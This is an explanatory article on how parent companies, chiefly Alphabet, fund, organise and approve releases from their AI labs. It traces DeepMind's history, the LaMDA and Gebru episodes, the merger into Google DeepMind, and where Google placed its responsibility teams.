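# How parent companies shape what their AI labs release and how they are organised

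## How an AI lab gets money, chips and permission to release inside a large company

Several of the most capable AI systems come from research groups inside much larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which owns Google; Meta Superintelligence Labs to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft AI to Microsoft; and the Qwen team to Alibaba, a Chinese retail and cloud group. Each is, or aims to be, a frontier lab, meaning a group that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A lab's parent company controls its budget, leadership and legal commitments, and often decides when and in what form the lab releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and deal with investors, customers and chip suppliers themselves.

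### What a lab needs

Building a frontier model requires compute (processing capacity, counted in chips and the hours they run), expensive researchers, data, and users whose behaviour shows where the model fails. The parent company controls most of these. It buys the chips and builds the data centres. Google also designs its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which its lab shares with Google's products and cloud customers. The parent also sets salaries and grants the shares that make up much of a senior researcher's pay.

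A parent company can give its lab data and users, but its promises to those users also limit what the lab can do. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Few labs could reach that many people alone. David Bledin, who leads Google's Responsible AI team, told investors on a call in November that Alphabet does not train generative models on raw personal data from Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Photos, according to the transcript Alphabet (2026) published.

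The lab's own asset is its people. A lab earns research prestige through publications, prizes and scientific firsts, and this prestige helps it recruit and gives its leaders bargaining power. Product pressure works against the pursuit of prestige, because the parent wants research to help its products, revenue or competitive position soon.

### The annual budget

In most large companies the chief executive and the finance chief set the budget and the board approves it, so the head of the AI lab is one of several people asking them for money. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, described Alphabet's method at a conference in March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). The company adds up what its own businesses and its cloud customers want, converts the total into compute, and works out what it will cost. Then it considers what each block of compute should earn. Some returns are near and fairly certain,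 while others are distant, as those from the driverless-car unit Waymo were five or ten years ago. Ashkenazi treated the frontier models as a layer that supports the entire company.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have each spent more than $30 billion in a single quarter on capital expenditure, meaning lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). It kept its full-year forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026). Meta spent $33.9 billion in the quarter and raised the top of its full-year range to $145 billion, according to the same article. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the quarter to September 2025, finance chief Amy Hood said on the earnings call.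 That figure is a year older than the other two and includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

Alphabet forecast about $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and spent $91 billion. Ashkenazi explained that faster construction or earlier chip deliveries can bring spending forward, and delays can push it back. Gerut gives an expected figure of $300 billion for 2027, but according to Eastmoney, the company itself forecast only a significant increase. Alphabet's shares fell 7% on the day after its July results, and the selling sped up after Ashkenazi raised the 2026 range, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet soup* (2026). A lab's future supply of chips therefore depends partly on investors' patience with the whole company.

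Only some of this money reaches the lab. Alphabet says in its annual report that it has centralised its advanced AI research and frontier-model development, and it books the cost at group level, outside the Google Services and Google Cloud segments. Alphabet (2026) reported a group-level loss, mainly from this shared research, of $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier. By the third quarter of 2026 the group-level cost had reached $7.7 billion, which covers researchers' pay, their use of the data centres and some corporate overhead. Because the cost does not reduce the reported profit of Search or Cloud, the heads of those businesses have less reason to oppose it, and the lab makes its case for funding to the chief executive and the finance chief.

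### The split of chips and the choice of research

Once a budget sets how many chips the company will own, the company must still divide them among training new models, running the parent's products and renting capacity to cloud customers. Ashkenazi expected about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, to go to Cloud. Alphabet can move TPUs from one use to another, so the division can be disputed throughout the year. Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he sets aside an hour each week for decisions on TPUs.

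In July 2026 Ashkenazi told analysts that demand for computing capacity from cloud customers and Alphabet's own businesses still exceeded what the company could provide, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026), and Alphabet had agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Research teams are in a weak position during a shortage because, unlike cloud customers, they have no contracts. This is part of the background to the 2026 dispute over TPUs inside Google. Meta has tried to use the shortage to attract recruits by promising more compute per researcher than its rivals offer.

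The head of the lab usually chooses the research direction, within the limits set by how chips are divided. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a big enough scale. Whoever hands out chips therefore decides which ideas are properly tested. Executives higher up decide on the largest projects. Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told analysts in July that the company was putting a great deal of compute into Gemini 4, then its next family of models, and planned to release a new model almost every month. Telling investors about such plans fixes much of the lab's agenda.

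### Launch approval and the form of release

Google, which has described its launch decisions in more detail than most companies, approves models separately from the products that use them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Bledin told investors that a product's owner is accountable for both its commercial success and its risk. The owner's team must register the launch, assess its risks, run the tests those risks require and attest to the results before the launch software allows the launch. A health product, for example, must pass health-specific tests that Google's clinical staff support.

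The people who want the launch therefore usually make the decision. If a severe risk remains after all safeguards, however, the product team cannot proceed alone, and the Trust & Compliance Committee, a group of senior executives, reviews the decision. Bledin said that outright delays over unresolved disputes are "pretty rare" and attributed this to constant work between reviewers and product teams before launch. That may be right, but delays would also be rare if reviewers seldom pressed an objection to the end, and Bledin did not say how many launches were changed, postponed or dropped. Alphabet's board and an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors sit above the committee (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). The council advises and has no stated power over a launch.

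How a company releases a model is as much a business decision as a safety one. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, and the company cannot recall them afterwards. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's own products or programming interface. A preview is limited to selected users. The parent's chief executive usually makes the final decision on whether a model is open or closed, because that choice determines how the company will earn money from it. Lab leaders and safety reviewers tend to have more influence over a preview. In October 2026 Alphabet gave Gemini 4 Carbon, then its strongest model, to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders first, while the US government was still testing it.

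### What testing costs: an invented example

Suppose a lab trains a model on 40,000 chips for 90 days. The run uses 40,000 × 90 × 24 = 86.4 million chip-hours and, at an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, costs $172.8 million. The lab then runs safety tests on 2,000 chips for 30 days, which use 1.44 million chip-hours and cost $2.88 million, one sixtieth of the cost of training.

A team that assesses risk needs few chips but a lot of time before launch. In this example, compute is no reason to cut tests, because all 40,000 chips could finish the same computation in 36 hours. The tests take a month because people have to devise attacks, read the answers, repair the safeguards and test again, and more chips would not speed up that work much. Meanwhile, the finished model earns nothing and a rival may release first. If the parent wants a new model almost every month, a 30-day test takes up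 the whole interval between releases.

### Where the responsibility team sits

A responsibility team assesses a model's risks and social effects, while other staff build the model. What the team can see and stop depends heavily on its reporting line, the chain of managers it answers to, who can overrule it.

A team that tests models before release has the best access to them when it sits inside the lab. Its members can test a half-trained model, talk to the people who trained it and ask for changes while they are still easy to make. But the testers and the developers both report to the head of the lab. If that person wants the release, the testers have to take any objection to someone more senior to have it upheld.

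Bledin's team is instead part of Google's central Trust & Safety organisation, and covers dozens of models and hundreds of applications a year. A central unit answers to a different executive from the lab's, so the lab's leaders cannot simply overrule it. It also sees how people abuse products across the whole company. But it tends to start work on a model later than a team inside the lab would, and it relies on the lab for access and explanation. Bledin described working closely with Google DeepMind to test models and develop safeguards.

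Some companies place the work in legal or public policy. Staff there usually read test results and seldom handle the model itself. Their objections can still carry great weight, since few product managers will overrule a lawyer who warns that a launch would break the law. They have much weaker grounds for objecting when no law covers the risk, and policy staff also have to defend the company in public. Large firms often combine these arrangements, as Google does. Under every arrangement, the team remains inside the parent company, and a chief executive who is determined to launch can overrule it.

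### Model cards, safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

A model card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in a 2019 paper. Google DeepMind now publishes full test results for its frontier models in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. The report for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, was more than 200 pages long. These documents let outsiders check what the company tested, but they come out with the model or after it, too late to affect the decision to launch.

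A safety framework is meant to work earlier. It is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and models that speed up AI research. Staff test how close a new frontier model comes to these levels before its first outside release. Each level has an alert threshold slightly below it, and a model that crosses the threshold triggers a response plan. If a model reaches the level itself, staff must write a safety case, an argument that others can assess, to show that safeguards have made the risk acceptably low.

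Google keeps a good deal of discretion. It may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers. For misuse risks, it may judge that its own release adds little danger if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, so one firm's lax release can loosen another's standard. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Google says "the appropriate governance function" makes the final judgment, but does not name that body.

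Safety frameworks spread through promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release with outside experts involved, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework, define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Google had published its first framework on 17 May, four days before the summit. It published the second in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, which the companies had accepted as their deadline.

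Neither set of commitments carried a penalty. Google made the promises, and they cover Google DeepMind as part of Google. The leaders of a lab inside a larger company can remind the parent of such a promise but cannot enforce it. Legislators have since made some of the promised measures compulsory. Bledin listed California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as binding law, and said that California and New York now require companies to publish their frameworks.

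### Memos, insiders and denials

Much of the public knowledge about these decisions comes from leaked memos, unnamed employees and company spokespeople. An authentic memo is good evidence of what leaders told their staff and when. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because the writer wanted to persuade, and it doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan. False statements to investors carry legal risk, which is a reason to trust the figures companies give them. The framing deserves less trust; for example, Alphabet's own investor relations staff grouped and asked the questions that Bledin answered. Unnamed insiders may have witnessed a decision, but they may also have argued for the losing side, and a reader can rarely tell whether several sources saw the same thing independently or heard it from one another.

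The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports complaints from unnamed people that researchers sometimes lose out to paying customers. Google answered that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. Both statements can be true, because a rigorous process may still leave researchers short. Ashkenazi has said publicly that about half the compute goes to Cloud and that demand exceeds supply. This makes the complaint plausible, but it doesn't show how many researchers went without chips or whether any project failed as a result.

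## DeepMind and Google Brain as separate labs, 2014 to 2022

Between 2014 and 2022 Google, and later its holding company Alphabet, funded two AI labs whose work overlapped and whose leaders reported to different people. Jeff Dean, one of Google's longest-serving engineers, helped start Google Brain inside the company in 2011 and later ran the research division it belonged to. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 but did not disclose the price. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, puts it at $600 million, while Tim Smith of the news site Sifted puts it at $400 million.

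Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind, because it had cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would remain a separate organisation. Google already had a lab, so it was mainly buying people. In Hodson's view, Google was better off with DeepMind's researchers in a separate organisation than at Facebook or Apple.

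Brain worked closer to Google's products. The division that housed it produced the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). DeepMind produced scientific firsts, such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google staff tended to think of DeepMind as a group whose ideas might never reach a product. DeepMind did do some applied work, and in 2016 it claimed a 40% energy saving from algorithms that cool Google's data centres. But some insiders told Hodson that such boasts were overblown, and Google had used algorithms for this long before.

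### What DeepMind cost

DeepMind remained a British company after the sale and had to file accounts every year. The figures below come from BNN Bloomberg for 2017 and 2018, Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) for 2019, TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) for 2020, and DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023) for the last two years.

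| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019 (slightly less if Hodson's figure of £282 million for 2017 is right). Much of the money went on staff, whose costs nearly doubled in 2018 to £398 million. DeepMind's parent covered the losses with loans. DeepMind owed it £883 million according to the 2018 accounts, and a year later Google's Irish unit waived a loan of £1.1 billion along with the interest.

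DeepMind stopped making losses in 2020, when its revenue tripled and its costs rose only from £717 million to £780 million. Its customers were Alphabet and Alphabet's subsidiaries, so the group could choose how much to pay for the research. An unnamed source suggested to the broadcaster CNBC that the jump in revenue might be "creative accounting", and DeepMind did not comment. The later accounts point to a more routine explanation. Alphabet may have paid the lab's costs plus a margin, a common arrangement between companies with the same owner. Revenue exceeded costs by between 6% and 9% in each year from 2020 to 2022, and when costs fell by £244 million in 2022, revenue fell by £284 million. If so, neither the profits nor the earlier losses are evidence of how much DeepMind's work was worth to Alphabet.

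DeepMind's accounts are better evidence of how dependent the lab was. All of its revenue in 2021 and 2022 came from other Alphabet companies. Its directors treated it as a going concern (a business that can pay its debts) because Google LLC had promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months. Its staff were legally employees of other Alphabet companies.

### The ethics board and the talks on independence

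When Google bought DeepMind, it promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the lab's technology, and it reportedly also accepted a limit on military use. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the promise was part of a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab created it. Another unnamed source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. The companies did not publish the members' names. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

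Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but the protection the source described was narrow. It applied to AGI, which did not exist and which somebody would first have had to recognise, and it left Google free to control nearly everything the lab did before then. It would also have been awkward to enforce, because if Google had broken the agreement, directors whom Google could replace would have decided whether to go to court in DeepMind's name. According to Companies House, the British company register, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all left DeepMind's legal board of directors on 24 January 2014, and an attorney with an address at Google's California headquarters joined it that day. Hassabis continued to run the lab.

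DeepMind's founders wanted more independence and negotiated with Google for years. They proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought that no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google objected that it had put too much money into DeepMind for such a structure to make sense, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Parmy Olson reported the refusal in the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the plans, and The Verge summarised the report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

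Olson also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would now oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. The fate of the original Ethics Board remained unclear. DeepMind didn't deny the talks. Its spokesperson said it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy. It probably did have autonomy in its daily research, but the founders had been asking for control that Google could not take back.

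Google could refuse because the founders had little leverage. A breakaway lab would have needed new data centres and around £1 billion a year from another funder, and it could not have taken its past work without the owner's consent. According to Companies House, a holding company has had at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind, and the right to appoint and remove its directors, since November 2019. The founders could still resign, and Hodson describes the staff's loyalty to Hassabis as a real source of power, since Google would have lost much of what it had paid for if they had followed him out. But a source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis also lost an ally in December 2019, before the talks ended, when Larry Page, the Google co-founder most sympathetic to DeepMind's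 aims, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive.

### How far research prestige went

DeepMind's fame gave it time and a wide choice of problems. About 280 million people watched AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Hodson describes such publicity as a way of managing the executives above the lab. It was especially welcome when critics were accusing Google of invading privacy and spreading false news. Other loss-making parts of Alphabet fared worse under its finance chief, Ruth Porat. The company halted the expansion of Google Fiber, its internet service, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" next. Instead, the lab later spent heavily on AlphaStar, a system for playing the video game StarCraft II that had little commercial use.

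In November 2021, Hassabis announced Isomorphic Laboratories, a new company that would build on AlphaFold to discover drugs (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). He would lead it at first while remaining head of DeepMind. AlphaFold's scientific success had thus given him a business to run outside Google's product divisions, though Alphabet still owned it.

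Google took over DeepMind's health unit, DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had set up in 2016. The unit built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and appointed an Independent Review Panel to oversee the work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind Health would join it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to documents released under freedom of information law. DeepMind replied that everyone had agreed to the move, that no contracts had yet passed to Google, and that none would without the hospitals' consent. People close to the health team told Hodson that the takeover had angered staff.

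The review panel had no power to prevent any of this. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was mostly for show, according to several people familiar with the matter. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed, and pointed out that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality to the company. The deciding difference between health and protein folding was probably that Google wanted a health business of its own, and so had a use for the unit.

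DeepMind managed its publicity tightly, partly because it feared alarming people about AGI. Some researchers complained that they needed layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper.

### Why Google held back LaMDA

Google executives repeatedly turned down requests to release a chatbot built by the company's own researchers, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building the chatbot as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 paper under the name Meena. Noam Shazeer of Google Brain, who had helped invent the transformer, joined the work, and the team renamed the system LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The two men asked Google to let outside researchers use it, tried to get it into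 the Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration.

Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, gave the fullest account of the safety reasons. He said that the team proposed a limited release, like the one OpenAI had chosen for GPT-2, and that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman was less specific, saying that the system had gone through many reviews, that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons", and that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

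Google did show LaMDA in public. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai presented two prerecorded conversations in which the model spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In August 2022 Google let small groups of people in the United States try restricted demonstrations through an app. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said that Google had also considered a release at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his views caused controversy among staff. Google later fired him, so he is not a neutral source. De Freitas and Shazeer had already left in late 2021, after Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release, and founded a chatbot company, Character.

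OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Dean cited both safety and business concerns in their answers, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Newsio (2022). Dean said that language models "can make stuff up", that factual accuracy matters a great deal in applications like search, and that bias and toxicity matter in others. He also said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. At the time, ChatGPT had about a million users, while Google's search engine had billions.

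Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives also feared for search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers questions directly could also take visitors away from the websites Google links to and worsen its disputes with publishers. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because they all favoured caution about releasing a chatbot. An invented answer can harm the person who believes it and damage a company whose business depends on trustworthy answers, so Google could be sincere about safety without having to choose between safety and profit.

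### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had proposed model cards in 2019, led Google's Ethical AI team, which was also in Dean's division. In 2020, while the LaMDA team was asking for a release, they and several colleagues inside and outside Google wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that these models use a great deal of energy, pick up prejudice from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and produce such fluent text that readers may think the models understand it.

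Google executives told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said in December 2020 that Google had fired her by email for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining to colleagues about it. But Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the research was not rigorous enough. Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before their deadline and had ignored relevant research. He also told them that Gebru had set conditions for staying that the company would not meet.

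Neither side disputes that executives tried to keep Google's name off the paper. Whether Gebru resigned depends on how one reads the exchange about conditions. The charge of poor research looks like a weak reason for so drastic a demand, since an academic conference accepted the paper after peer review and published it in March 2021. A company may hold its staff to a stricter standard than a conference does, but Google did not show that it applied the same standard to favourable papers.

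Two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google researchers sent management a list of demands, including new policies and changes of leadership. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network, and in February it dismissed her, alleging that she had broken its security rules. Fortune reported the same month that Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, would lead a new centre for responsible AI that brought the Ethical AI team together with other groups working on fairness. A person familiar with the change said that Megan Kacholia, who had dismissed Gebru, would no longer oversee the ethics researchers.

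Croak reported to Dean, who had publicly defended the company's side of the dispute. The researchers therefore had a new manager, but the same senior executive still oversaw both them and the people who built LaMDA. In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of the ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA on stage. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued in a post the institute republished that teams prepare such announcements for months, so Google must already have been planning this one when it removed Gebru. The timing is weak evidence for that, because the presentation came more than five months after Gebru's departure, and people briefed on the matter told the Wall Street Journal that researchers prepared the LaMDA examples only days before the conference.

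A better reason to connect the two decisions is that both involved concerns about bias and toxicity. Gebru's paper had warned about these risks, and Dean cited them in December 2022 among his reasons for Google's holding LaMDA back. Executives evidently took the risks seriously when deciding what to release, but they seem to have been much less willing to let Google's own researchers publish a general case against the technology.

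### Whether separation made Google careful or slow

Keeping the labs separate in these years could be seen as a success. DeepMind was free of most product pressure, neither lab had to ship a chatbot, and Google did not put an unreliable system in front of billions of people. One could also argue that separation wasted Google's lead, because the two labs competed for researchers and chips and trained large language models independently, DeepMind's Gopher in 2021 and Google's PaLM in 2022. Pichai, who combined the labs in April 2023, said that doing so would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

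Brain and DeepMind both held back chatbots. LaMDA, which came from inside Google, stayed mostly in-house, and DeepMind did not publicly release Sparrow, a chatbot it described in a September 2022 paper. Distance from the parent does not explain this caution, since it should have made DeepMind more careful than Brain. Executives above the researchers refused to release LaMDA, and they would have had the same reasons to refuse if Alphabet had owned a single lab.

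The timing of the change also counts against the idea that separation kept Google careful. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, while the labs were still separate, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the group responsible for its AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Gennai suggested that a score of "80, 85 percent" might be enough on fairness, though child safety still required 100%, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, which drew on LaMDA's technology, and said that it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Google also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, which may account for part of the change but does not explain why Google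 would accept a lower score.

Google was slow to release a chatbot, but its two-lab structure is a poor explanation for the delay. Google had a working chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, so divided research cannot have kept the product off the market. Duplicated work may well have hurt Google more in training larger models, where chips and senior researchers were scarce, though nobody outside the company can say how much. The delay was not clearly a mistake, either. Microsoft had to limit its Bing chatbot within weeks of launching it in February 2023, after users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers. Google changed its mind because a competitor's success made waiting look more dangerous to its search business than releasing a flawed product.

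## The merger into Google DeepMind and its releases, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT threatened the search business that paid for both of Google's labs and brought in about 60% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, according to Fortune. Google declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, Search Engine Land reported. It also gave staff 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor, according to Quartz, which drew on a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees.

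Google's public position changed just as fast. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior Google researcher, told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for Google to let people produce material "en masse without any controls", according to Fortune (2023). Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft planned to present its new Bing. Pichai called Bard an "experimental" service, Fortune reported that day.

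At the search antitrust trial later in the year, the US Department of Justice used this speed to argue that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held its products back to protect its search monopoly. Google replied that it had moved slowly because the technology was dangerous, Fortune (2023) reported. The department had a motive to read the delay as it did, because it had to show that Google had harmed consumers. A sincerely cautious company might also have panicked. Under either explanation, Google had loosened its release standards before it reorganised its labs.

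### One lab and one stock of chips

Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and two unnamed people told Alba and Love that he would leave management. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, took over what remained of Google Research, including its work on responsible AI. The merger gave Hassabis most of Google's own work on frontier models, two years after Google had refused to let him put DeepMind beyond its control.

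Hassabis later gave a practical reason for the merger, saying on a podcast that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, 2026). In the earlier invented example of 40,000 chips, two labs that split the chips equally can each put 43.2 million chip-hours into a model over 90 days. A single lab can put 86.4 million into one model in that time, or finish a model of the smaller size in 45 days. Doubling the compute does not make a model twice as good, but a single lab also avoids repeating the same failed experiments, and its best researchers all work on the same system.

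Hassabis gained more from the merger than anyone, and he gave this explanation almost three years later. But it matches what Pichai told staff at the time and what he did next.

Alphabet had started to draw DeepMind closer before the merger. In February 2023 it told investors that DeepMind would leave "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for ventures with less immediate impact on the business, and would count as a corporate cost from that year. Alphabet said this was because its other businesses were now using DeepMind's technology. The change took the lab out of a group of ventures whose losses investors watch closely and whose managers must keep explaining when those losses will end, though it did not by itself alter the lab's funding. DeepMind's researchers had once worried about being "Porated" over such losses. The change also implied that DeepMind's work was now part of the main business,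 which made it harder for the lab to argue that it should be left alone.

### Moving the app and the developer teams into the lab

Some teams in Google Research went on training models for another year. In April 2024 Pichai moved all of this work to Google DeepMind. In a memo to staff, which Google published as *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that the change would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give Google's product divisions a single point of access to the models. Google had already combined the teams that run its machine-learning infrastructure, partly to allocate compute better. Google Research kept its work on computing systems (including quantum computers), basic machine learning and applied science.

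In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, led by Sissie Hsiao, moved to Google DeepMind from the division that runs Search and advertising. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the later stage of development, when researchers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. It depends heavily on seeing where users run into trouble, so Pichai had a sound technical reason to put the app and the model under one manager.

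Google expanded the lab again in early 2025, adding teams that offer models and tools to outside developers. It wanted to build the best platform for them, according to Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race*. Later that year Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, to build the lab's models into Google's products.

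The founders also added pressure. Hassabis told the podcast that Brin had returned to regular work in 2023 and was writing code for Gemini. In a February 2025 memo, Brin advised staff to come to the office every weekday and described 60 hours a week as the "sweet spot" of productivity.

Each of these transfers removed a handover. Before October 2024, the lab passed a finished model to an app team with a different boss and its own schedule. This took time, but it also meant that a second set of managers had to decide whether the model was ready for the public. In his memos, Pichai discusses only the time. Smith had reported that DeepMind was originally meant to do research without concern for making money. By 2025, its chief executive ran a consumer app and a developer business, and product pressure came from inside the lab as well as from above it.

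### Where the responsibility teams went

In the same years, Google also moved its responsibility teams to different parts of the company. In 2022 it moved Responsible Innovation, the group under Jen Gennai that reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, to the Office of Compliance and Integrity. That office is part of global affairs, which also handles law and public policy. Google said in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that the aim was more centralised governance across the company.

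The AI ethics researchers stayed in Google Research under Marian Croak. A year after Google promised to double their number, it declined to give Tech Brew (2022) any figures for staff or funding. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February to join Gebru's new research institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams were growing. Hanna was not a neutral source, but Google could have settled the question by disclosing how many researchers it had.

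In early 2024 Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team. Gennai and another influential member, Sara Tangdall, left suddenly. About 90% of the team moved to Trust & Safety and the rest stayed behind, according to Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, and some employees doubted that Google would keep up the work.

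The break-up left the reviewers under the same top executive, because Trust & Safety was also part of global affairs. They joined a larger unit that already enforced rules across Google's products, but they lost their founder and their standing as a separate group with one task. It is not publicly known whether they went on to do fewer or milder reviews.

In his April 2024 memo, Pichai also moved Google Research's responsible-AI staff to Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built". He said other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust & Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points.

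The move gave these researchers better access to models during training. After a year of reporting to Manyika, whose main job was not shipping Gemini, they now reported to Hassabis, who was responsible for shipping it. Six months later he also took over the Gemini app. Trust & Safety remained outside the lab as a check on it. Google kept this mixed arrangement until 2026, when it moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

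### The withdrawn image generator

Google launched Gemini in December 2023, eight months after the merger, and reported that it beat ChatGPT on most industry benchmarks. Two months later, the Gemini app was producing historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google had tuned the system to show people of many backgrounds, and it did so even in historical scenes where that was wrong. Google withdrew the feature. According to Quartz, Hsiao gave the team time to fix it, and Google brought it back in August 2024.

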